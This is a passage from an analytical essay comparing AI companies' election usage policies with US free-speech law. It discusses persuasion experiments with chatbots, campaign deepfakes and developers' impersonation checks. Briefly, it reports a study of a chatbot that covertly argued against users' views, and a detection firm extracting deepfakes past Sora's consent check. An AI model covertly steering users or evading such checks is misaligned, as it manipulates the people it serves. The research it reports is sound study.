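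Relaxing a rule also reduces the number of violations, even if users' behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a week before the midterms, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, while requests that broke the election rules appeared in about 0.002 per cent of conversations. That is about one violation for every 250 conversations about elections. The count would not include a volunteer's request for an honest fundraising letter, which the rules of June 2024 prohibited.

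### Intent, falsity and harm

American law seldom punishes a political statement without proof that it was false, that the speaker was at fault and that it harmed somebody. The developers' rules usually require less proof, and how much less depends on a few words in each rule.

| Words in the policy | Must the user intend to deceive? | Must a statement be false? | Must anyone be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
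| "False or misleading information" in politics (Anthropic) | No | No, misleading is enough | No |
| "Falsely appear to come from" a candidate or outlet (Anthropic) | No | Only the apparent source | No |
| "In order to mislead people" with fake accounts or outlets (Anthropic) | Yes | Only the impression of who is speaking or how many agree | No |
| "In order to deceive" (Google) | Yes | No, a misleading claim is enough | No |
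| "Could confuse authenticity" (OpenAI) | No | No, possible confusion is enough | No |
| "Defamation" (OpenAI) | Not defined; the law requires fault | Yes, if the word has its legal meaning | Yes, if the word has its legal meaning |

The word "misleading" in Anthropic's rule removes the most protection. Suppose an advertisement says, truthfully, that a senator voted against a veterans' bill eleven times, but all eleven votes were procedural and took place on one afternoon. A state that banned the ad for being misleading would face strict scrutiny. Anthropic's rule covers the ad, and on a literal reading it also covers a user who copied the figure from a newspaper and didn't know the votes were procedural. The actual malice rule would protect that user from a defamation suit. Most political advertisements leave out something that the other side thinks essential, so Anthropic can't be applying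 the word that broadly.

Google's phrase "in order to deceive" makes its rule more lenient toward honest mistakes. Someone who accidentally gives a Google model the wrong polling date for a leaflet has not broken the rule.

Anthropic's phrase "falsely appear to come from" concerns the source of a statement, so it can cover a statement that is accurate. Suppose a campaign generates a video of its opponent reading aloud an article he really wrote ten years ago. The words are his, but he never made the recording. If the video is not labelled as synthetic, the rule on elections applies. Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns applies only if the user impersonates somebody "in order to mislead people". A parody account in a senator's name could therefore break one section but not the other, depending on how obvious the joke was.

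Except for those on defamation, hardly any of these rules depend on whether the content hurt anyone. This is less severe than it sounds, because a developer that waited for proof of harm could close accounts afterward but could never refuse a request.

### Eight requests under the law and four policies

The table applies the law and four of the policies to eight requests that a campaign or a voter might make. The verdicts are interpretations of the published texts, and a model may behave differently. The column on American law describes the general position, but some states have stricter statutes that nobody has yet challenged.

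| Request | US law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack ad whose claims are all true | Protected | Forbidden in volume; unclear for one ad | Allowed unless misleading | Allowed | Allowed unless it creates a false light |
| A realistic parody clip of a candidate, unlabelled | Protected if a reasonable viewer would see the joke | Forbidden if viewers could think it genuine | Probably forbidden | Allowed if not meant to deceive | Allowed unless deceptive, defamatory or in a false light |
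| A candidate's message in her own cloned voice | Legal, with limits on automated calls | Consent satisfies the likeness rule; the campaigning rule still applies | Allowed if labelled as synthetic | Allowed if nobody passes it off as a real recording | Allowed if the campaign is open about using AI |
| A fake endorsement from a real mayor | Uncertain; the mayor may be able to sue | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Forbidden |
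| A leaflet with the wrong polling date | Probably punishable if deliberate | Forbidden if meant to interfere or keep people from voting | Forbidden, even by mistake on a literal reading | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Forbidden if it materially misrepresents the facts |
| A thousand honest texts, each tailored to one voter | Legal to write; telephone law limits some automated sending | Forbidden | Allowed if they do not hide their artificial origin | Allowed unless spam | Allowed unless spam |
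| A fabricated quotation from an opponent | Defamation if damaging and made with actual malice; otherwise usually protected | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to deceive | Forbidden |
| An unsigned leaflet about a ballot measure | Protected, though paid ads may need a sponsor's name | Probably allowed for one leaflet | Forbidden if it intentionally conceals a sponsor | Allowed | Allowed if the author is open about using AI |

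The policies agree most closely on forbidding fake endorsements and fabricated quotations. A state would struggle to ban either outright, because such lies may not damage anyone's reputation. A fake quotation in which an opponent praises a popular policy might even help the opponent. The decision is easier for a developer, because the user is asking for words that a real person never said, and this is often clear from the request.

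The companies disagree most about the thousand tailored texts. Each text is legal and honest, so any objection has to be to the number or the tailoring. A campaign that used Claude for this would have broken Anthropic's rules on 11 November 2026 but not on 13 November.

The request with the wrong polling date is the only one on the list that a state could probably punish as a lie about the election itself. It is also the one where an innocent user is most likely to need help. If a volunteer copied last year's date by mistake, a model that refused instead of correcting it would leave the error in the leaflet.

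Anthropic's rule on sponsorship may conflict with one of the firmer parts of First Amendment law. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine Margaret McIntyre for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. People have good reasons to leave their names off a leaflet, such as an employer on the other side of the issue. Whether someone in McIntyre's position could use Claude depends on what "sponsorship" means. If it means money or an organisation behind a message, the rule covers a property developer who secretly pays for a residents' campaign, but not a woman who writes and prints her own unsigned leaflet. If it means authorship, the rule covers her too. Anthropic could remove the doubt by limiting the clause to paid or organised messaging.

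## Honest persuasion: limits on scale and targeting

Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre over her unsigned leaflets, though nobody accused her of lying. Truthful political advocacy like hers has the strongest protection in American free-speech law, and the Supreme Court has refused to weaken that protection even when a speaker pays for help, stays anonymous or is a corporation. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging applies to truthful advocacy too.

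### Why a state could hardly copy OpenAI's ban

Colorado once made it a felony to pay people to collect signatures for a ballot proposal. Paul Grant and other campaigners, who were proposing to free the state's truckers from a regulator, needed 46,737 signatures in six months and concluded that volunteers alone could not collect them. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that it reduced the campaigners' audience by limiting how many people could carry their message and for how many hours. He added that it made the proposal less likely to reach the ballot and so become a subject of statewide debate.

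Colorado argued that the campaigners could still spread their ideas in other ways. Stevens answered that the First Amendment also protects their right to choose the means they think most effective. The state feared that paid collectors would accept false signatures, but it had no evidence of this and already punished forgery. It also seemed to suggest that it could limit the speech of people rich enough to hire collectors. Stevens replied, quoting an earlier case, that advocacy's potential to persuade voters is "hardly a reason to suppress it".

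Justice Stevens returned to the point in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), writing that "effective speech can be no less protected than impotent speech". Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature was partly based on scale, since it exempted personal letters not reproduced by machine for general distribution. McIntyre had written her leaflet on a home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. The Court still applied its most demanding test, though it left open whether a state could justify a narrower duty to identify the author.

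*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) concerned who may speak. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for certain election messages. The Court had once accepted that government could restrict corporate political spending because corporate wealth could distort political debate, but here it rejected that reasoning. Under the decision, government may require corporations to disclose that they are behind a political message but may not suppress it.

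If a state enacted OpenAI's ban on using AI to produce advocacy about candidates, parties or ballot measures in bulk, the law would be content-based, because a shoe shop could still send ten thousand tailored advertisements. Like Colorado's law, it would shrink the audience a campaign could reach. The state would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and wanting to give the public time to adapt does not prove harm.

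The state's best chance would be a law limited to campaign chatbots, which compose their own replies, because a court might doubt that any person had chosen the words. Grant testified that his side also improvised, coming up with additional arguments when a passer-by hesitated. The Court treated that as a clear example of protected advocacy, but it involved human speakers.

### Where the two companies draw the line

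Suppose a school board candidate wants shorter bus rides for rural pupils. Under OpenAI's rules, she may use ChatGPT to draft a speech, but not to turn the speech into separate letters for parents, retirees and bus drivers, even if she checks every letter herself. She also may not connect ChatGPT to a texting service or have it answer voters' questions on her website.

OpenAI's rule favours words that a person will deliver, which limits a campaign to what its people have time to say. OpenAI must be concerned about more than mistakes, since checking the letters would be enough to address those.

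Anthropic would let her do all of this as long as she did not deceive anyone. Its *Election safeguards update* counts creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that its models should fulfil. The company's policy would stop her from generating forty letters to the local newspaper from invented parents, or from hiding that a bus company had paid for her leaflets.

The rule against hidden sponsors resembles the disclosure duties that *Citizens United* allows, but the rule against fake personas is harder to reconcile with *McIntyre*. Some of McIntyre's leaflets claimed to express the views of "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS", although she acted alone except for some help from her son and a friend. Anthropic forbids fake organisations that mislead people about how widely a view is held. A strict reviewer could apply that rule to her leaflets, which the Supreme Court protected.

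### What the persuasion experiments found

The case for limiting honest messages depends partly on how persuasive they are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The researchers compared participants' ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

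A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message it had written. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. Models persuaded best when researchers told them to use facts and evidence. That instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the instruction was simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than one point.

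The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. But in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a persuasive chatbot without intending to deceive anyone.

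Those conversations were about policies. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that supported real candidates. A conversation of about six minutes moved Americans nearly four points on a 100-point scale, considerably more than standard video advertisements usually do, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Brewminate reported that this was the effect of a pro-Harris chatbot on Trump supporters, and that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points. The average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points, perhaps because opinions of the candidates there were less settled than opinions of Trump and Harris.

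AI persuades people better than human persuaders do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups, including 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

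The models' advantage came from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

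All of these experiments recruited people to have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and campaigns usually struggle with the first step. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters from three states used for everyday tasks.

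For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted opinion very little, by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been on a ballot, the effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

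Four in ten people in the first group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to prompt conversations about the economy. The arguments that did appear were short. People in this group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues tested whether a developer could secretly steer its own users, so their result does not show what a campaign's chatbot would achieve. The open conversation is closer to what an honest campaign would offer, and it worked about ten times better than the hidden one. A rule that banned only deception would leave campaigns free to use the more effective method, though they would first have to find voters willing to talk to a chatbot about politics.

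### The case for a limit on scale

OpenAI's ban makes most sense as a response to chatbots' ability to hold many inaccurate conversations at little cost. The models in the 2026 experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a campaign could run thousands of these conversations in an evening. An opponent can reply to a television advertisement but may never learn what a chatbot told one voter in private. Voters are also unlikely to catch the errors. In those experiments, whether participants felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. American courts prefer rebuttal to bans, but someone has to notice a false claim before anyone can rebut it.

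A ban on all scaled campaigning also spares the developer from judging which campaigns are telling the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies with persuasive models could tilt political contests by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A company that refuses to write bulk messages for any campaign does not have to make that choice.

OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is that people need time to adapt. This could justify a temporary ban if people were adapting, but voters cannot get used to campaign chatbots they never encounter. Letting some campaigns use them openly and studying the results would help more.

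### The case against it

The ban burdens small campaigns the most. A US Senate candidate can hire a firm to write letters for twelve kinds of voter, while a school-board candidate has to write them herself in the evenings, perhaps with help from a friend who writes well. Colorado's law had a similar effect on campaigners without enough volunteers. The 2026 researchers also note that cheap, capable persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

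A campaign that OpenAI turns away can also take its honest messages to another developer, such as Anthropic. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. The campaign could also use an open-weight model. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop. With that addition, the small model persuaded at least as well as a version of GPT-4o released the year before.

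People can get around any developer's rule, including one against fake news bulletins, by switching tools. A company that refuses to make a fake bulletin at least doesn't produce that forgery itself. But the harm from flooding depends on the total number of messages from all sources, so one company's ban may barely reduce it.

The evidence against tailored messages is weaker still. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages persuaded much better than a single generic message. This agrees with the 2025 *Science* study about tailoring but not about conversation. Tailoring can matter on some issues. Velez and colleagues cite earlier research in which opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the message was matched to the person. Even so, nothing in these experiments suggests that sending three honest letters about buses, one for each kind of reader,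 would do more harm than sending everyone the same letter.

The results support some limits on automated political conversation, but not a limit on scale as such. A developer could allow the segmented letters. It could also let campaigns run chatbots if the bot says that it is an AI working for the campaign, it relies on material the campaign has checked, and the campaign keeps a record of what the bot told voters. These conditions would be a precaution, since none of the experiments followed a real campaign's chatbot through an election.

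### Signals of scale that a developer can see

A developer sees requests and replies, but usually not the letters that reach voters. Three signals could still help it to detect scaled campaigning.

| Signal | When it is visible | When it disappears | Permitted work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | One account requests thousands of political messages | One letter with a blank for the name becomes 50,000 letters in other software | A political scientist generating messages for an experiment |
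| Links to sending tools | The model itself operates a texting or email service | Staff paste the text into the service by hand | A campaign emailing its own staff about a planning meeting |
| Repeated templates | The same request returns with a different type of voter each time | Staff divide the requests among several accounts or models | A briefing translated into six languages |

Usage volume is the weakest signal because it doesn't show how many voters receive the result. Repeated templates are better evidence of tailoring, but the developer has to read the requests to tell targeted appeals from translations. OpenAI lists translation among the work that campaigns may do, but a Spanish version of a leaflet sent only to Spanish-speaking households could be both a translation and a targeted appeal.

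A link to a sending tool is the most useful of the three because it shows that the text is going to other people. Campaign chatbots are even easier to detect, because they have to call the developer's model for every reply and normally work from standing instructions that name the candidate and the arguments to make. OpenAI can therefore enforce the chatbot part of its ban, which is the best supported, more easily than the part that covers segmented letters.

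Enforcing Anthropic's rules takes different kinds of evidence. Some deception is clear from the request itself, as when someone asks for forty comments from forty invented residents or instructs a chatbot to call itself a volunteer named Beth. Hidden sponsorship is much harder to find. If the bus company pays for the school-board leaflets, the request and the finished text may not mention it, and Anthropic would have to learn about the payment from a journalist, a rival or a campaign-finance record.

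## Depicting yourself, depicting an opponent, and impersonation

A campaign that clones a voice can mislead voters about who is speaking, just as one that hides its sponsor misleads them about who is paying for a message. Cloning raises three questions: whose likeness the material uses, whether that person agreed, and whether the audience will be wrong about who is speaking. Laws and usage policies tend to treat cloning as a single wrong, but in real cases the answers to these questions vary independently.

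| Case | Whose likeness | Did they agree? | Is the audience misled about the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York mayor Eric Adams's automated calls in Mandarin, 2023 | The sender's own | Yes | No, though some listeners thought he spoke Mandarin |
| Senate Republicans' video of Chuck Schumer, 2025 | An opponent's | No | Probably; the words are his, but he never said them on camera |
| Andrew Cuomo's ad about Zohran Mamdani, 2025 | An opponent's | No | Hardly |
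| Bruce Blakeman's ad with a struggling Tooth Fairy, 2026 | Nobody's | There was nobody to ask | No |
| The fake Joe Biden call, 2024 | The president's | No | Yes |
| The false number that the Biden call displayed | Nobody's | The number's owner had not agreed | Yes |

### Candidates who clone themselves

Adams's calls used a clone of his voice to tell New Yorkers about city services in languages he does not speak. He said people had stopped him in the street because they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. The calls had misled them about which languages he spoke, but not about whose message it was. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played supporters a speech in his cloned voice, based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. In July 2024 Representative Jennifer Wexton, whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the US House through an ElevenLabs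 clone of her earlier voice.

Cuomo began his 2025 general-election campaign for mayor of New York with an ad that used AI-generated scenes of him trading on the stock exchange, driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Regular internet users would recognise the scenes as AI at once, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). His rival Mamdani replied, "Maybe a fake Cuomo is better than the real one?"

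A candidate can consent to the use of her own likeness, but the scene shown may still be false. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that, during the 2026 Texas Senate primary, Jasmine Crockett's campaign would not answer directly when reporters asked whether AI had generated an image of her with a massive crowd. If AI did generate the image, Crockett would have used only her own likeness and still misled voters about her support.

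### Real words in invented footage

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted a 30-second video of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Schumer had told the news site Punchbowl that "every day gets better for us" while explaining that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) reported that Punchbowl published only the text. The NRSC generated footage of Schumer saying the sentence and grinning, with a small "AI GENERATED" mark in the corner.

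The committee's spokeswoman defended the ad by saying that the words were Schumer's own. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have laid the quotation over a photograph, as campaigns often do. The footage added a grin that the NRSC had invented, so viewers saw Schumer enjoying a shutdown, whereas Punchbowl's readers had seen a politician explaining a strategy.

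Later ads departed further from the record. In March 2026 the NRSC released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read out his old posts for more than a minute. The NRSC's published transcript includes remarks between the posts, such as "So true, so true" and "Should have been a preacher". Dale found no evidence that Talarico had made the self-praising comments. Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, then ran an ad in which a fake Talarico scribbled on a Bible with crayon. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ad drew on real remarks but changed some of the wording and dropped context.

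In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor went further. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the campaign's ad had an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro say he had fast-tracked data centres "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions". Garrity was free to make that accusation in her own voice, but the ad presented it as a confession by Shapiro. The fake Shapiro did also say that AI had created the ad.

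In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a libel case, the Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a person's words in a printed quotation does not amount to knowing falsehood unless it materially changes their meaning. The Schumer video would do fairly well under that test because it quotes him exactly, so he would have to argue that the grin changed the meaning. Shapiro would have a better case than Schumer if the accusation was false and viewers thought the confession was real.

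Critics objected to Cuomo's ad against Mamdani for a different reason, calling it racist and Islamophobic. It showed Mamdani eating rice with his hands, followed by invented supporters who included pimps, drug dealers and a Black shoplifter in a keffiyeh. Cuomo's campaign posted it about twenty minutes into a mayoral debate on 22 October 2025 and quickly deleted it, according to PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash after campaign releases, then deletes* (2025). TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery* reported that Cuomo's spokesman called it an unapproved draft. Few viewers could have believed the scenes were real, and a cartoonist could have drawn the same insult, so a rule against impersonation would not have covered the ad.

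### The fake Biden call

Biden stayed off the ballot in New Hampshire's January 2024 Democratic primary after his party moved the state from its early place in the calendar. Local supporters ran a write-in campaign for him. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had a contract to get a rival candidate, Dean Phillips, onto the ballot in two other states. He later said Phillips's campaign knew nothing of what he did next.

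On the morning of Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to a magician in New Orleans, who used ElevenLabs to turn it into two recordings in Biden's voice. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The script opened with a complaint about Republicans and the word "malarkey", a Biden favourite that Kramer chose to get attention. Then it told Democrats, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

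Kramer also chose a false number for the calls to display. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the write-in campaign, and Kramer had found it in federal campaign filings. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to answer. On Sunday evening, two days before the primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. Confused voters called the number back, and its owner left a dinner to deal with them and spent the next day correcting the message. These details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services. The League of Women Voters, which later sued Kramer, said the whole scheme took 36 hours.

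The FCC responded on 8 February with a ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act requires callers to have the consent of the person they call, unless an exemption applies. It does not require the consent of the person whose voice they copy, and the ruling did not ban cloned voices, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) pointed out. A candidate who clones her own voice for automated calls therefore has to meet the same consent requirement as someone who clones the president's.

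In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had checked. The fine was for displaying a false caller number, so the FCC would have needed a different case against him had he displayed his own. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the FCC had not accused Kramer of breaking the law on artificial voices, nor had it accused Lingo Telecom, the carrier that paid $1 million to settle its part in the case.

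New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had meant them as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was an unofficial straw poll, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself one. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that the jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

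The League and three voters did better in a civil suit, where they needed to show only that their claims were more likely true than not. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under federal voting and telephone law and two state election laws, one of which forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from. It recommended $7,500 for each voter, though all three had recognised the call as fake and gone on to vote. A judge approved the recommendation in the court's November *Order* (2025). The result is a weak precedent because Kramer never appeared and the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The injunction, which is more useful as a model, bars him from making automated election calls with a recording that convincingly misrepresents what someone said "without that person's prior express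 consent".

### Why a false speaker is easier to prohibit than a false claim

Whether Biden recorded the message was a yes-or-no question, and the White House answered it the next day. Claims about a politician's views are seldom that easy to settle. In Michigan, a Republican-leaning group generated a scene of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game whose cards read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group told CNN that his public statements, and documented records about him and people close to him, supported the ad. A judge would have to weigh those statements and records, and decide what the scene implies about El-Sayed, before calling it a lie.

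A ban on impersonation also leaves people free to deliver the same message in their own voice. Kramer could have telephoned the same people as himself and urged Democrats to stay at home. He would have lost only Biden's authority, which he had no right to use. Laws against campaign lies failed because officials would have been deciding which political claims are true, but that objection has much less force against a ban on impersonation. The federal ban on misleading caller numbers goes further, applying to anyone who intends to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call is about.

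The acquittal shows the limits of this advantage. A jury can still disagree about who counts as a candidate, and about whether a voice impersonates someone who is never named. A rule that depended only on whether listeners would wrongly believe that a particular real person was speaking would have avoided both arguments.

The Schumer video is a harder case because the NRSC put its own logo on it. Nobody who noticed the logo would think Schumer had sponsored the ad, but many might think he had said the sentence on camera. A rule on impersonation has to cover false depictions of a person as well as false claims about who sent a message, and it needs to protect satire that uses such depictions.

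### Attack-only rules and consent rules

In Georgia, a Republican group ran an ad mocking the campaign of Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, for its spending on hair and makeup. The ad showed him having beauty treatments and didn't disclose that the footage was AI-generated. A law against only damaging fakes would cover that ad but not one from Ossoff's supporters that used fake footage to make him look heroic. The same bias counted against Montana's rule on negative depictions.

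Fixing this by requiring consent for every generated depiction, flattering or hostile, would be neutral only on paper. Politicians agree to flattering depictions and refuse hostile ones, so the rule would give every official a veto over one form of ridicule. It would ban Cuomo's ad about Mamdani. It would also ban a video, described by Tuquero (2026) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, in which Talarico, dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, sings a parody about transgender children.

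New York Governor Kathy Hochul said in January 2026 that she would move to ban AI depictions of candidates in political ads within 90 days of an election, according to 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*. Blakeman, her Republican opponent, later ran several AI ads about her. In one, a man outside a police precinct asks a fake Hochul, "Want some crack?" Blakeman described his use of AI as humour and satire. Hochul's ban would have blocked some of her challenger's advertising in the weeks when voters were paying most attention.

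The law would also have burdened Republicans more than Democrats. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 AI-made or AI-enhanced political ads by early September, and Republican candidates or groups had sponsored 80 per cent of them. Even if courts accepted the law as neutral, anyone enforcing it would look partisan, as would a developer enforcing the same rule.

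Texas avoids part of this problem. Its law covers deepfake videos made with intent to deceive and published to injure a candidate or influence the result, so a flattering fake can count. But prosecutors have to prove the intent, and the law applies only in the last 30 days before an election. The NRSC's ad about Talarico and Paxton's Bible ad both came out earlier.

A better rule would require the depicted person's consent only if viewers would take the depiction for a real recording. OpenAI's rule on likenesses works roughly this way. Under such a rule, the Schumer video would need Schumer's permission, but the Mamdani ad would not need Mamdani's.

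### What developers' checks catch

Developers have tried several mechanisms, and each one stops some legitimate work.

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it | What it wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live consent: the person records a new sentence or a short video of their face | Clones that a stranger builds from old recordings | A willing person who lies; a skilled impressionist | A speaker like Wexton, who needs old recordings because she can no longer speak clearly |
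| Blocked voices | Clones of politicians on the list | Local candidates and newcomers | A listed politician's own clone, unless staff make an exception; parody |
| Blocked names | Any request that names a listed person | Descriptions that leave out the name | Harmless pictures and obvious jokes |
| Opt-out form | Pictures of people who have filled it in | Pictures of everyone else | Satire of officials who opted out |

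Before the 2024 election, ElevenLabs relied on a "No-Go" list that blocked cloning of the voices of hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities. The company also required contact and payment details from anyone cloning a voice. The list would stop another clone of Biden's voice, but it would probably not protect a school-board candidate whose rival clones her voice from a recording of a public meeting, and local voters have fewer reporters to correct the fake. ElevenLabs now offers a form for reporting unauthorised use of one's voice, but this helps only after somebody has heard the clone.

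Blocking politicians' names is a cruder approach, because it stops harmless images as well as disinformation. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that in March 2024 Midjourney refused a request from Associated Press journalists for an image of Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach, and that a second attempt triggered an abuse alert. Days earlier, users had been able to generate images of Biden eating ice cream. The company had a reason to act, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had reported that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65 per cent of tests, compared with 41 per cent across all four tools tested. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the block as temporary and said that people determined to make deepfakes would find other tools.

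By October 2025, companies had taken different approaches. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video tools to show fifteen public figures at a protest, CJR reported. Grok allowed all of them, and Meta's tool refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, and OpenAI asked public figures who objected to fill in an opt-out form. OpenAI's video app, Sora, instead depicted a real person only if that person had created a "cameo" of themselves for others to use. Google had recently loosened its rules.

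The cameo comes closest of these to a real consent check, because a person who doesn't respond is treated as having refused. An opt-out form instead requires each politician to find out which companies exist and write to them. Even with the cameo check, the detection company Reality Defender got deepfakes out of Sora within a day of its release. Meta's and Grok's tools failed to produce an accurate likeness of Mamdani even when they didn't refuse, so being little known sometimes protected a newcomer better than any policy did. That protection disappears once a tool accepts an uploaded photograph.

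### Which line a developer can check

A developer can verify that a person agreed to have their voice cloned. The candidate records a new sentence once, and her staff can then use the clone for translated calls or a speech she is too ill to give. For someone like Wexton, the company could confirm consent by video call or through her office. It could easily do these checks for a few hundred campaigns, but checks for every town council race would have to be automated, and some impostors would get through.

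A developer cannot verify that someone is an opponent. The NRSC was not running against Schumer, and the group that attacked El-Sayed was not on the ballot in Michigan. A user can claim to be a supporter, and an ad agency may work for both sides. Even if the developer knew everything about the user, it would still have to judge whether each depiction was hostile, which would bring back the viewpoint problem.

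The workable distinction is between people who have agreed to be depicted and people who have not. For those who have not, the test is whether the depiction would confuse viewers, so a developer can let a campaign mock Mamdani but refuse to generate a video of Schumer speaking a real quotation that he never said on camera. The NRSC would lose little by this, because it could still print the quotation over his photograph.

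## Labels, watermarks and visibly artificial images

The NRSC's video of Chuck Schumer carried a small "AI GENERATED" mark, and some state laws and usage policies allow a realistic fake if it has a label. A labeling requirement still lets speakers publish whatever they like, but it makes them add words they did not choose, and American courts treat that as a burden on speech too.

### When the law can make a speaker disclose

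Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to attach information to one's own speech. Judges accept it most readily when it concerns election money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld a duty to report who had given and spent the money. The Court applied a test now known as exacting scrutiny, which requires the disclosure to have a substantial relation to an important government interest. Reporting helps voters see who is backing a candidate, deters corruption and lets officials enforce donation limits.

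In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclosure by eight votes to one. The group had complained that a spoken disclaimer would take up four seconds of a ten-second advertisement. The majority answered that disclosure rules may burden speakers but "do not prevent anyone from speaking".

The Court is warier of required disclosures outside campaign finance. California required notices from pregnancy centres, most of which opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres had to state in their advertising that they had no medical licence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), five justices held that both requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The first made centres advertise abortion, which they existed to oppose, when the state could have publicised its services itself. The second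 would have forced a centre whose billboard read "Choose Life" to add a 29-word government statement, in as many as thirteen languages.

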